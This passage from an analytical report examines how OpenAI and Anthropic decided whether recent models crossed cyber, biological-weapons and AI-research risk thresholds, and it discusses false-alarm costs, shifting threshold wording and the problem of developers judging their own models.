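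The confirmation took about three and a half weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled a set of 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which let it run commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, said without qualification that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

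The August statement was about what the tests had failed to rule out, whereas the September finding rested largely on what the model had done. A working attack on a hardened browser shows that the model can produce one, without any need for a confidence interval. OpenAI still had to judge whether successes against a browser and an operating system meant that the model could attack "many" critical systems. But this doubt hardly affects the decision, because by then the probability that Astra was above the threshold must have exceeded any reasonable cut-off.

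### Three verdicts on one Claude model

Anthropic has used the same reasoning since at least May 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons, and deployed it under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards than it had used before. It now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI research. For Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported these determinations:

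| Threshold | Verdict | Evidence cited | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Treated as reached | About as capable as earlier models that Anthropic "conservatively" treated this way | Judgement carried over from earlier models |
| CB-2: could replace scarce expertise in developing new weapons | Not reached | Experts found few new ideas, misreported literature and errors that non-experts missed | Judgement |
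| AI research: could replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up their work | Not reached | 55.8% on an internal engineering test, against a line of 85%; no sustained doubling of progress due to AI | A count against a judged line, and judgement |

The engineering score is the only figure here that a reader could treat as a Type A result. Sampling error is a minor issue, because the score is 29 points below the threshold and even a test of 50 problems would have a margin of about 14 points either way. Whether the threshold is in the right place matters more. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, but nobody can check this until such a model exists.

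"No sustained doubling" is hard to interpret because, to know how much AI has sped up research, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without it, which it can't observe. A doubling also has to last for some time before it counts as sustained, so this sign would appear only after the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic adds that METR's external tests agreed with its assessment.

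The verdict on CB-2 relies on expert judgment, which is the hardest evidence for testers to repeat because few people are qualified to judge a plan for a new biological weapon, and each needs a lot of time with the model. The experts' findings on Opus 5.5 are more reassuring than a bare "no" because they identify particular weaknesses. But an expert attacker could correct some of these, just as an expert could choose among an agent's suggestions in the best-of-N tests.

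Anthropic infers whether its smaller models cross a threshold from the results of its larger ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so the company concluded that Sonnet does not reach the higher thresholds either. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, it ran only automated tests of chemical and biological abilities, without human experts. Haiku did better than the much larger Mythos 5.1 at one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The inference probably holds, because Haiku had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences, but the result shows that a model can be less capable overall and still be better at a step that matters.

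### Why act on a small chance?

Most of the argument for precaution rests on comparing the harm from the two kinds of error. If missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer that waits for proof will wait too long to act. The known errors in capability tests strengthen the argument, since many of them make a model look less capable than it is.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed danger. A developer can relax its safeguards after further tests, but it can't undo an attack or recover a model stolen because security was too weak.

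When capabilities are rising fast, a false alarm often means only that safeguards start early. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex was below High in February. OpenAI would have paid for safeguards that this model didn't need, but within seven months it had a model at the level above High. It says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February, so the early start also gave it practice. If a model below the threshold will have a successor above it in six months, the false alarm costs roughly six months of spending on safeguards, minus what the developer would have spent preparing them anyway.

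### False alarms and worn-out thresholds

Some of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer's users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Anthropic restricts some biology research on Opus 5.5 because the same knowledge could help with weapons. If these safeguards keep defenders from finding flaws before attackers do, C₁ includes a security risk, and the cost ratio may be well below 20.

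A developer that follows the cost rule will also raise many false alarms. If it treats ten models as having crossed a threshold, and each had a 21 percent chance of being capable, about eight of the alarms will be false. This policy still minimizes expected harm if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but people outside the company will see mostly false warnings and may then ignore a correct one.

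The phrase "cannot rule out" makes this worse because it gives no probability. Taken literally, it is true of almost any model, since no finite number of failures brings the upper limit on p to zero. One developer might use it for a 3 percent chance and another for 60 percent. A statement such as "we think there is a 20 to 40 percent chance that the model is above the threshold, and we act above 5 percent" would be more useful. Outsiders could then compare one determination with the next and eventually check whether the developer's probabilities were accurate.

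A precautionary label can also remove the incentive to find out whether a model is dangerous. Once a developer has applied the safeguards, learning that the model is dangerous changes little, and the next model gets the same label. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the median expert on one test of fixing laboratory protocols and better on another in virology, but OpenAI treated it as High in biology, as it had its other recent models. Anthropic wrote in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes its threshold for significant help with known weapons. That was about sixteen months after it first applied stricter safeguards for a similar reason.

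A threshold also loses meaning when its wording changes as models approach it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records such a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a capable team without being able to replace its best scientist would seem to cross the old threshold but not the new one. This difference matters because Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 on the grounds that it could not substitute for scarce expertise.

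The policy has also moved away from yes/no thresholds in general. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that version 3.0 puts more weight on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. An overall assessment can account for a 10 percent chance, whereas a threshold forces it into a yes or a no. However, outsiders would find it much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to weigh risks than a promise to act at a stated threshold.

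### When the developer is the judge

The weakness of all these determinations is that a company is judging its own product. Under the cost rule, this matters even if everyone is honest about the probabilities, because the developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delays, lost customers and engineering work, while other people suffer most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad for society as a false alarm, and the developer would bear all of the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so its own cut-off is 33 percent instead of 5. The model with a 21 percent chance of being capable falls between the two cut-offs, so clearing it would benefit the developer but harm society.

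A company can also have reasons to count an uncertain result as crossing the threshold. It may enjoy announcing that its model is too powerful to release freely, and it would suffer badly from a disaster traced to a model it had cleared. But neither motive is likely to lead the company to set the cut-off where the public would want it.

Some outside critics agree with the verdicts but distrust how the companies reached them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that the company's process was breaking down and might well produce the wrong decision on a later model. Parv Mahajan, writing on a forum, accepted the conclusions about chemical and biological risk in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, but found serious problems with the rigour of the card's reasoning.

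Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because early models were so far below the higher thresholds that almost any process would have cleared them correctly. JCGM notes that there are fewer chances for a wrong decision when a factory rarely makes anything close to the limit. Each new model is likely to be closer to the thresholds, and correct results on easy cases don't show that a process can handle hard ones.

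It would help if testers estimated q and a regulator or another public body set the ratio of C₂ to C₁. That ratio is a judgement about how much harm to other people is acceptable, and a public body has a better claim to make it than the company selling the model. If the public body fixed the cut-off before the test, the company could not adjust it after seeing the result. The company could still favour a low estimate of q, so someone outside it would also need to see the logs, the number of trials and the reasons for each judged probability.
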